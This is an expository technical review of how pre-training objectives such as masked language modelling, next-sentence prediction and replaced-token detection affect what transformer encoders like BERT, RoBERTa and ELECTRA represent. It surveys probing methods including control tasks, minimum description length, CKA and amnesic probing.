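# How Pre-training Objectives Shape What Transformer Encoders Represent

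## Encoders, training objectives and the models compared

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each word or piece of a word. Search engines, classifiers and question-answering systems can work from these vectors instead of the raw text. The network learns to produce them during pre-training, a long first phase in which its developers run it over billions of words and score it on a prediction task. The task might be to restore a hidden word, spot a word that does not belong, or tell whether one passage followed another, and the answers come from the text itself. The task and the formula for scoring it together make up the training objective. Different tasks call for different information, so one would expect the choice of objective to affect what the vectors represent. Researchers have disagreed since 2018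 about the size and nature of these effects.

In 2018 Google released BERT, the best-known encoder, which had one objective about words and another about pairs of passages. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added the second because they thought language modelling does not directly capture the relationship between two sentences. Within a year a team at Facebook had dropped it, and another team, mostly at Google, had replaced it with a harder task. The disagreement left open whether word-level tasks miss information about how sentences relate to one another and only a task about whole passages supplies it. That claim sounds plausible but is difficult to test.

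### From text to vectors

Before the network sees a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the program breaks rarer words into pieces. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Each entry has a starting vector that is the same wherever the token appears. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector is 768 numbers long. BERT adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. At this stage, "bank" is represented the same way in "the bank of the river" and "the bank raised its rates".

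The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, using an operation called attention, and then transforms each token's vector separately with a small feed-forward network. It passes one vector per token, of the same length as before, to the next layer. After a few layers the two "bank" vectors are less alike, because each has taken in information from the tokens around it.

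An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. This gives a score for how much j should influence i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the new vector for i is the weighted sum of all the values. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) writes the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. Real layers run several such operations in parallel.

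An attention mask determines which tokens can influence which. Under a bidirectional mask, each token can draw on all tokens in the text. Under a causal mask, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In a text of four tokens, the bidirectional mask permits all 16 pairings and the causal mask permits 10. In "the bank of the river", for example, a causal mask makes the vector for "bank" depend only on "the bank", however many layers the model has. Only the vectors for "river" and later tokens can reflect which kind of bank is meant.

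### Encoders, decoders and both together

Encoders and decoders are transformers that differ mainly in their attention masks. An encoder has a bidirectional mask, so the vector it outputs for each token can depend on the whole text. A decoder has a causal mask, which prevents each vector from depending on later tokens. This allows it to generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it.

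An encoder and a decoder can otherwise have the same architecture. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT the dimensions of OpenAI's first GPT model, a decoder, so that they could compare the two, and they describe the architectures as nearly identical apart from the masking. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained finished encoders for a while on next-token prediction with a causal mask, then switched them back. Only the mask and the computation of the score changed between the phases.

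An encoder-decoder has two stacks. The encoder reads the input under a bidirectional mask, and the decoder writes the output from left to right, using the encoder's vectors. BART, from Facebook, is an encoder-decoder. Both of its stacks produce vectors, so a finding about "BART's vectors" is hard to interpret without knowing which stack they came from.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A new network starts with random parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers in its matrices. During pre-training it makes predictions, and a formula called the loss measures the error in each one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. BERT's training consisted of a million such updates,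 each computed on 256 sequences of text.

A prediction head is a small output layer that converts the encoder's vectors into the predictions used to compute the loss. To restore a hidden word, BERT's head takes the vector at that position and produces a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Because the head is shallow, the vector must already contain whatever the prediction requires, in a form that a shallow layer can use. The objective shapes the encoder because corrections computed from the loss pass back through the head to every layer beneath it.

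The attention mask and the training objective also limit each other. A bidirectional network cannot learn by predicting each next token in plain text because its input includes the answer. Devlin and colleagues write that each word could indirectly "see itself". Training must either hide the answer with a causal mask or remove it from the input. Encoders and decoders therefore seldom share an objective, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the objective.

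BERT's input contains two special tokens that don't represent words. [CLS] comes at the start of every sequence. Its vector can draw on the whole input through attention, and BERT's heads use it when a task needs one answer for the whole text. [SEP] marks the boundary between two segments. A segment is a contiguous stretch of text, which Devlin and colleagues confusingly call a "sentence" even though it often contains several. BERT also adds a vector to each input token to show which segment it belongs to. Input packing, the rule for filling a training sequence, varies between models. BERT's sequences contain two segments, while RoBERTa's contain one run of consecutive sentences that continues into the next document when one ends.

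In fine-tuning, a developer replaces the pre-training head with a new one and trains the whole network further on a labelled task. A three-way classifier on top of the smaller BERT adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to a network of 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their fine-tuning results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors, whereas pre-training a network of that size took four days on 16 TPU chips. Because fine-tuning changes every layer, a score obtained afterwards reflects both the pre-trained vectors and the later training. Researchers therefore also use probes, small classifiers that leave the encoder unchanged.

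### Token-level and sentence-level objectives

Token-level objectives attach their labels to single tokens. The oldest one used for encoders like BERT is masked language modelling (MLM), in which the network predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides of them. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced replaced-token detection (RTD). In RTD, a small generator network fills the hidden positions with plausible words, and the main network classifies every token in the text as original or the generator's. In causal language modelling (CLM), the network predicts each token from the tokens before it. In denoising, the objective of BART, the network reconstructs a text from a corrupted copy.

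A sentence-level objective uses one label for each pair or group of segments. In next-sentence prediction (NSP), the second of BERT's two tasks, the network decides whether the second segment followed the first in the source or came from another document. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing NSP with sentence-order prediction (SOP), in which the network decides whether two consecutive segments of one document are in their original order or reversed.

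The objectives differ greatly in how many labels they produce from the same text. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, MLM at BERT's rate of 15 per cent produces about 77 labels, CLM produces 511, RTD produces 512, and NSP or SOP produces one. Every model compared here that has a sentence-level objective also has a token-level one, so the relevant question is what the extra label adds.

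Devlin and colleagues also use "token-level" and "sentence-level" to describe tasks, meaning the uses of a finished model. Question answering is token-level in that sense because the output marks words in a passage. These task labels are separate from the labels for pre-training objectives. A token-level objective can involve distant words as well as nearby ones, since the right filler for a gap may depend on something three sentences earlier. How much a network learns about sentence relations in this way has to be measured.

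The objective also determines how the [CLS] vector is trained. BERT and ALBERT learn to predict a label for a pair of segments from that vector. RoBERTa has no such label, and researchers who need one vector for a sentence often average its token vectors. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, averaged token vectors for every model they tested except BERT and ALBERT. Devlin and colleagues warn that even BERT's [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

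### The models

Most of the evidence concerns nine models, eight of which were released between 2018 and 2021. M stands for million parameters, and "base" and "large" are the developers' names for two standard model sizes.

| Model | Objective | Architecture | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | MLM + NSP | encoder | 110M base, 340M large | 16GB: books and English Wikipedia |
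| GPT-2 (2019) | CLM | decoder | 117M to 1,542M, in four sizes | 40GB of web pages, no Wikipedia |
| RoBERTa (2019) | MLM | encoder | about 125M base, 356M large | 160GB: BERT's text plus news, web pages and stories |
| ALBERT (2019) | MLM + SOP | encoder; all layers share one set of parameters | 12M base, 18M large | 16GB, as BERT |
| BART (2019) | denoising | encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 layers | 121M base | 160GB |
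| ELECTRA (2020) | RTD | encoder, trained beside a small generator | 110M base, 335M large | base: as BERT; large: about ten times as much |
| DeBERTa (2020) | MLM | encoder; separate vectors for content and position | about 138M base | 78GB |
| DeBERTaV3 (2021) | RTD | as DeBERTa, trained beside a generator | about 184M base | 160GB |
| ModernBERT (2024) | MLM | encoder; accepts 8,192 tokens | 149M base, 395M large | 2 trillion tokens |

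The name DeBERTa covers models trained with two different objectives, so a result reported for "DeBERTa" without a version doesn't identify the objective. He, Liu and colleagues trained the original with MLM. He, Gao and Chen (2021) replaced MLM with RTD in *DeBERTaV3*. They also trained the released V3 models on twice as much text and increased the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 128,000.

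Parameter counts are less comparable than they look, mainly because vocabularies differ in size and some counts leave them out. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the layout of BERT-base, but its larger vocabulary adds some 15 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million. He, Gao and Chen report 100 million parameters for DeBERTa and 86 million for DeBERTaV3, excluding the vocabulary; BERT-base also has 86 million when counted this way. Adding the vocabularies, at 768 parameters per entry, brings the DeBERTa totals to roughly 138 and 184 million, so V3 has more parameters overall but fewer in its layers. The BART figure comes from Koto and colleagues, who list RoBERTa at 110 million and so seem to have left out the parameters its larger vocabulary adds; their number for BART may also be low. ALBERT is small because its 12 layers share the same parameters, which saves memory without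 reducing the network's depth.

The data column needs similar care. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained on 40GB of text from web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) add that they removed every Wikipedia page because Wikipedia is a common source for other datasets, and overlap with the test material could complicate their analysis. Clark and colleagues describe two base-size ELECTRA models, one trained on BERT's text and another, ELECTRA-Base++, trained far longer on the larger collection.

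The amount of text a network processes also differs from the size of its collection, because developers train on the same text many times. BERT's million updates covered at most 131 billion tokens, or about 40 passes over its books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa's longest run made 500,000 updates on about 8,000 sequences each, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. Five years later, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained ModernBERT, which has a much revised architecture, on a similar number of tokens (2 trillion).

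Developers have mostly judged these models by fine-tuning them on a handful of English benchmarks:

- GLUE is a collection of nine datasets that test the classification of sentences and sentence pairs, for instance by grammaticality, sentiment or sameness of meaning.
- MNLI, one of the nine, tests whether a model can tell if a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
- SQuAD tests whether a model can find the words in a paragraph that answer a question; version 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer.
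- RACE tests reading comprehension with four-option questions from English examinations for Chinese middle- and high-school pupils.

None of these directly tests how sentences in a continuous text relate to one another. RACE probably comes closest, since its passages are long and many of its questions require reasoning.

Differences between the models' scores or vectors are easy to find but hard to attribute to any one column of the table. BERT and GPT-2 have different objectives and different attention masks, and about three quarters of BERT's words come from Wikipedia, which GPT-2's training text excluded. RoBERTa drops BERT's sentence-level task and was trained on ten times as much text. The cleanest pair is BERT-base and the ELECTRA-Base trained on the same data, which match in size and layout, but ELECTRA both replaces MLM with RTD and drops NSP.

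## How to tell what an encoder represents

To compare what BERT-base and ELECTRA-Base learned, researchers have to work out what the models' vectors contain, which they can't do just by looking at the 768 numbers in each vector. They usually say that the vectors "encode" some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or whether one sentence contrasts with the next. This can mean that a classifier can recover the property from the vectors, that it can do so easily (from a few examples or with a simple rule), or that the model uses the property to make its own predictions.

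These claims need different evidence. A classifier's accuracy, compared with suitable baselines, helps show whether the vectors contain the information. Measures that also count the effort of extracting the information help show how easy it is to extract. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's predictions change too.

### Probes and control tasks

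To probe an encoder for parts of speech, a researcher takes text in which linguists have labelled every word, runs it through the encoder and stores each word's vector at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and measures its accuracy on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the word's vector and A and b contain the probe's parameters. With 45 labels and 768 numbers per vector, the probe has 34,605 parameters.

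A probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. For example, it could learn to label parts of speech much as it would from the raw text.

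Control tasks measure a probe's capacity to memorise. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so every "dog" might be labelled 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

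Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 encoder built from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. A linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on tagging and 92.8 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra capacity had gone almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point.

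Scores on control tasks can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on a control task with random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The encoder's vectors contain each word's identity, which is most of what a control task requires. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report accuracy and probe complexity together, because either is easy to game on its own.

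### An untrained encoder as baseline

As another check, the researcher trains the same kind of probe with the same labels on vectors from a network that has the same architecture but still has its random starting parameters. Anything this probe recovers cannot be a result of pre-training.

*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) reprints probe results for BERT-base from Jawahar and colleagues (2019). A probe for sentence length scored 96.2 per cent on the trained network and 92.5 on an untrained one. A probe for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped scored 87.0 on the trained network and 50.1 on the untrained one, where guessing gives 50. The sentence-length score is therefore very little evidence of what BERT learned, even though it is the higher of the two, while training accounts for almost all of the word-swap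 probe's improvement over guessing.

An untrained network still gives each word its own vector and mixes the vectors through attention, so its output retains much of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT classified the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. The paper argues for routine tests against randomised networks and suggests narrower baselines, such as randomising only some of the layers, to help locate the source of the information.

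### Minimum description length

Hewitt and Liang had to restrict their probes by hand to get a clear difference between real and random labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead directly measured the effort needed to predict labels from vectors. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the vectors, N labels from K classes take N·log₂(K) bits. If she has a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it. The total number of bits is the codelength, an estimate of the minimum description length (MDL).

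Voita and Titov calculate the description length in two ways. In the online code, Alice sends Bob the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next portion in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the total each time. If the probe can learn the property from a small number of examples, most of the labels take few bits to send.

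The length of the variational code explicitly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's parameters. It is KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)], where α is a distribution over parameters that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution learned in training. The KL term measures how far β departs from α, so it is larger for a probe that needs many precisely set parameters. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels y given the vectors x, with parameters drawn from β.

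Longer datasets have longer codes, so Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, report compression:

compression = N·log₂(K) / MDL

Encoding 1,000 labels from four classes without the vectors takes 1,000 × log₂(4) = 2,000 bits. If the codelength using the vectors is 500 bits, the compression is 2,000 / 500 = 4. A compression of 1 means that the vectors did not shorten the code.

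Codelength can distinguish cases that look similar when measured by probe accuracy. Voita and Titov tested standard probes on ELMo's context-independent word vectors and found higher accuracy on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7), yet the random labels took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. They also compared the trained ELMo with a version that had the same word vectors but random layers above them. For grammatical relations between words, first-layer accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the trained layers and 90.3 with the random ones, while the online codelengths were 74 and 106 kilobits.

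Selectivity and codelength can still disagree about which layer is better. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4 points) than on its first (26.0). Voita and Titov, using the same task and data, got a shorter code from the first layer (85 kilobits) than from the second (103). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer. That would lower the layer's selectivity, but it would also shorten the code if it made the labels easier to predict. Which layer "best encodes" parts of speech therefore depends on whether help from word identity should count.

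How easily information can be recovered from an encoder depends partly on the kind of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the encoder lacks the information.

### Properties that occur together

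Even a selective probe may track something that accompanies the intended property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be defined the same way for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. Both score every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so they rank the reviews equally well. But only the second probe's output changes when someone adds or removes praise for the food.

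Klein found this with restaurant reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed nine times out of ten. Among probes with equivalent accuracy on one model, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. When Klein trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions were uncorrelated, the shift was only 2 to 28 per cent for the most accurate probes.

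This experiment used language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much larger than BERT, but the problem comes from the probe's training data and could arise with any encoder. It is an obvious risk when probing for discourse information, because the word "but" often accompanies contrast, and a probe for contrast may do little more than detect that word.

### Layers and sentence vectors

A researcher who probes a 12-layer encoder must also choose a layer. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) reports that, with averaged token vectors, accuracy for sentence length fell from 91 per cent at BERT's first layer to 59 per cent at its ninth. Over the same layers, accuracy for detecting swapped neighbouring words rose from 57 to 91 per cent. Comparing two encoders at the same layer can therefore favour whichever one's accuracy peaks there.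 Fayyaz and colleagues found that linguistic information was concentrated in later layers in ELECTRA than in BERT, and in earlier layers in XLNet, a 2019 model trained to predict tokens in shuffled orders.

Taking each model's best layer avoids that problem but introduces a smaller one, because the highest of 12 noisy scores tends to be too high, and the highest of 24 more so. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the layer on one set of labelled examples and reporting accuracy on another.

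Some researchers, including Tenney and colleagues (2019) in their work on BERT, train a probe on a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers and learn the weights during training. They then treat a large weight as a sign that the layer is informative. This works only if vectors from different layers have similar norms, or lengths. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as the others', that layer needs ten times the weight to contribute equally.

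Toshniwal and colleagues (2020) concluded from learned layer weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input word vectors for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Fayyaz and colleagues found that those input vectors are far shorter than the vectors in later layers, so the large weight may simply compensate for their short length. Rescaling the vectors first reduces this problem, and probing each layer separately avoids it.

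The choice of metric and layers can reverse the ranking of two models. Fayyaz and colleagues tested coreference with a probe that mixed all layers, and XLNet narrowly beat BERT on F1, a standard measure of classification quality (91.3 against 91.2). BERT led on compression at each model's best layer, 4.58 to 3.97. The same reversal occurred in classifying the relation between two nouns. Both the metric and the treatment of layers changed, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

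Probes for whole sentences need one vector per sentence, usually either the [CLS] vector or the average of the token vectors. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) compared the two for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three tasks, and averaging gave higher accuracy for all three models. *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (2020) found the same with relative clauses. The choice of vector could also change how models rank, since there is reason to expect averaging to help some more than others. RoBERTa has no objective that trains [CLS], so a comparison based on [CLS] could favour sentence-level objectives just because they train that vector.

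One of Alajrami and Aletras's probes tests whether the two clauses of a sentence have been swapped, which is close to a question about discourse. Using [CLS], it scored 78.7 per cent on BERT trained with MLM and NSP, and 65.5 per cent on a BERT that Alajrami and Aletras trained with MLM alone. NSP might have taught the first model about clause order, but the 13-point gap could also exist because the second model had no objective that trained [CLS] to summarise its input, or because it received half as many updates.

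### Comparing whole sets of vectors

Probes test for one property at a time. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares everything in two sets of vectors at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers and networks. A researcher runs the same texts through two encoders and stores one vector per text as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting the mean from every column, the researcher computes

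CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each encoder produced only one number per text, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. With longer vectors, it measures whether texts that are close together in one encoder are also close together in the other.

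Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. This is useful because two networks can arrange the same information differently across the 768 numbers in each vector. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by any such stretching cannot distinguish between encoders when their vectors have at least as many entries as there are texts.

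A low CKA between two objectives means little without a baseline, because training the same model twice also produces different vectors. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared a French encoder that had a period of causal training with one trained on MLM throughout. Their divergence, 1 − CKA, was about 56.5 per cent. Two MLM runs that differed only in the random seeds for masking and dropout diverged by 49.7 per cent, so switching objectives added about 7 points. All the runs continued from the same pre-trained encoder, so the baseline leaves out the variation that different starting parameters would cause. CKA also does not show which properties changed.

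### Whether the model uses the information

An encoder can contain information that its training task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. They selected training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on a model trained on these pairs still identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a model trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

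Much of the information came from the word vectors that Ravichander and colleagues started with. When they used random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent (guessing gives 50). Their models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. Still, the experiment shows that finding a property in an encoder's vectors does not prove that the encoder needed it for its training objective.

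To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove that property from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT's word prediction this way in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on the resulting vectors. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's prediction head.

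BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly when they were visible in the input. Removing information about named entities, such as people and places, reduced this to 83 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start did not reduce accuracy, although a probe had identified phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe can read information that does not affect the prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in pre-training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

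Removal can also damage unrelated information. For grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries. One control removed the same number of random directions, and another supplied the correct labels again to see whether performance recovered. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared the original procedure with mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on the average vector for that class. The table gives BERT's accuracy in predicting visible words after each removal, compared with 94.1 per cent before removal.

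| Property removed | Repeated probes: property | Repeated probes: random directions | Mean projection: property | Mean projection: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original procedure, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so the collapse in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection removed far fewer directions, and removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy still fell by 7 to 29 points with mean projection, which is better evidence that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, though the effect is much smaller than the original figures suggested. LEACE, a newer method that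 provably removes everything a linear probe could recover, gave similar results with somewhat smaller drops.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes the standard that an intervention should remove all of the target property from an encoder's vectors and leave unrelated information alone. This standard is harder to meet for discourse relations than for parts of speech, because relations such as cause and contrast are closely tied to particular words and topics. For example, an attempt to remove contrast might mostly remove information about the word "but".

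## Predicting masked tokens, and whether the target must be linguistic

Five of the nine models compared here learned by masked language modelling (MLM), alone or alongside a sentence-level task, so MLM is the natural baseline for the other objectives. Encoders that learn to predict only the first letter of the missing word, or a number computed from its spelling, do nearly as well on many of the same tests. This makes it less obvious that MLM works because filling a gap in a sentence takes some grasp of grammar and meaning, and so leads an encoder to represent both.

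### The loss and the masking rule

MLM begins with a set M of chosen positions in a text. A program corrupts the text at those positions, and the encoder reads the corrupted version x̂. The loss is

L = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̂)

where xᵢ is the original token at position i. In the form that Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) give in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, the probability of a token w at position i is

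p(w | x̂) = exp(e_w · hᵢ) / Σ_v exp(e_v · hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the encoder's output vector at position i, e_w is the context-independent vector for w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss therefore falls when hᵢ moves towards the vector of the missing word and away from the vectors of other words.

BERT's training program chooses 15 per cent of positions at random. It replaces 80 per cent of the chosen tokens with a special symbol, [MASK], replaces another 10 per cent with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. Devlin and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning, where [MASK] never appears.

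The sentence "The storm closed the airport on Friday, so we took the night train to Vienna and slept badly." has 20 tokens, counting the punctuation, and 15 per cent of them is three. Suppose the program chooses "airport", "train" and "slept", then masks the first, replaces the second with "sugar" and leaves the third unchanged (a typical draw would contain two or three masks). The encoder then reads "The storm closed the [MASK] on Friday, so we took the night sugar to Vienna and slept badly." With made-up probabilities for the right answers, the loss is as follows.

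| Original token | Token in the input | Probability of the original | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport | [MASK] | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| train | sugar | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| slept | slept | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| the other 17 | unchanged | no prediction | none |

The total is 3.10. The other 17 tokens affect training only as context for the three predictions. Nothing in the input marks "slept" as a word the encoder must predict, "Vienna" as one it need not, or "sugar" as a random substitution. Training therefore somewhat favors representing every visible word and whether it fits its context. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the rule produces about 61 masks, 8 random substitutions and 8 unchanged tokens that the encoder must still predict.

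### Token identity in the upper layers

In MLM, a token's vector supplies context for predictions elsewhere in the text, and at a chosen position it must also be used to predict the original token. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, traced how the balance between these uses shifts from layer to layer. They trained six-layer transformers on the same English text from the same starting parameters, with MLM, left-to-right prediction or translation as the objective. At each layer they grouped the vectors of common words into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about which word the vector belongs to.

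In the MLM model, this information declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. In the left-to-right model, which predicts the next word, the information declined from the bottom layer to the top. A second test, which counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word, gave very similar results. In the MLM model's upper layers, neighbouring vectors also became less likely to share a syntactic category. Changing the objective made much more difference than changing the starting parameters.

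This could help explain why probe scores often peak below the last layer. In the MLM model that Alajrami and Aletras trained, the score on the tense probe fell from 88.5 per cent at the eleventh layer to 83.9 at the twelfth, and the score on the probe for swapped neighbouring words fell from 86.5 to 82.3. They trained another encoder to predict a number computed from the hidden word's spelling, and its scores on those probes changed by 0.3 points or less between the same two layers.

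Whether word identity recovers at visible positions seems to depend on a small part of the masking rule. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, repeated the information measurement on encoders trained with different corruption rules. When they used [MASK] at every chosen position, information about visible input words did not recover in the upper layers. When they also made the encoder predict some unchanged tokens, it did. Under either rule, the upper layers must still predict the missing word at a masked position. On ordinary text, though, a choice about one token in ten can change how easily a probe reads word identity from an MLM encoder's last layers.

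Fine-tuning appears to erase most of this difference. With 40 per cent of tokens chosen, an encoder trained only with [MASK] scored 84.5 on MNLI and 91.6 on QNLI, a GLUE task about whether a sentence answers a question. An encoder trained with the 80/10/10 rule scored 84.3 and 91.2, but did slightly better on sentiment, with 93.0 against 92.8. Wettig and colleagues recommend using [MASK] alone, which is reasonable advice for developers who fine-tune, but these results don't show which rule gives better frozen vectors.

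Corrupting the input also affects which words the encoder relies on. Voita and colleagues found that rare words had an extreme influence on other tokens' vectors in the left-to-right model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the MLM model. When they retrained the other two models with 10 per cent of input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. Its absence in MLM encoders therefore probably comes from unreliable input and does not require predicting hidden words.

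### The capacity taken up by [MASK]

Meng and colleagues argue that MLM wastes part of the encoder because some of its 768 dimensions represent [MASK] during training and go unused when the encoder reads ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues measured effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for a given share of the variation in a set of vectors. If 10 directions account for 90 per cent of the variation, the effective rank at that threshold is 10, however many numbers each vector contains. They ran 5 million tokens through RoBERTa-base, once with 15 per cent of them masked and once with the text intact. The vectors from the intact text generally had a lower effective rank, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

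They also offer a proof that, in at least one layer, the masks must use some direction that the real tokens do not. At the input, all masks share one token vector and differ only in position, so together they span few directions. At the output, they must span many, because the encoder uses them to predict thousands of different words. Attention builds each new vector from weighted averages of the vectors below. If the masks used only directions that real tokens also used, repeated averaging would make all the vectors more alike until they lay along a single direction, and the encoder could no longer predict different words in different gaps.

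The proof covers only attention, leaving out the feed-forward networks and the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and could keep the vectors apart on their own. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the RoBERTa measurements as evidence that the problem arises in complete encoders. The measurements support that claim, but effective rank reflects how much the vectors vary, and a direction along which they vary little can still hold information that a probe can read.

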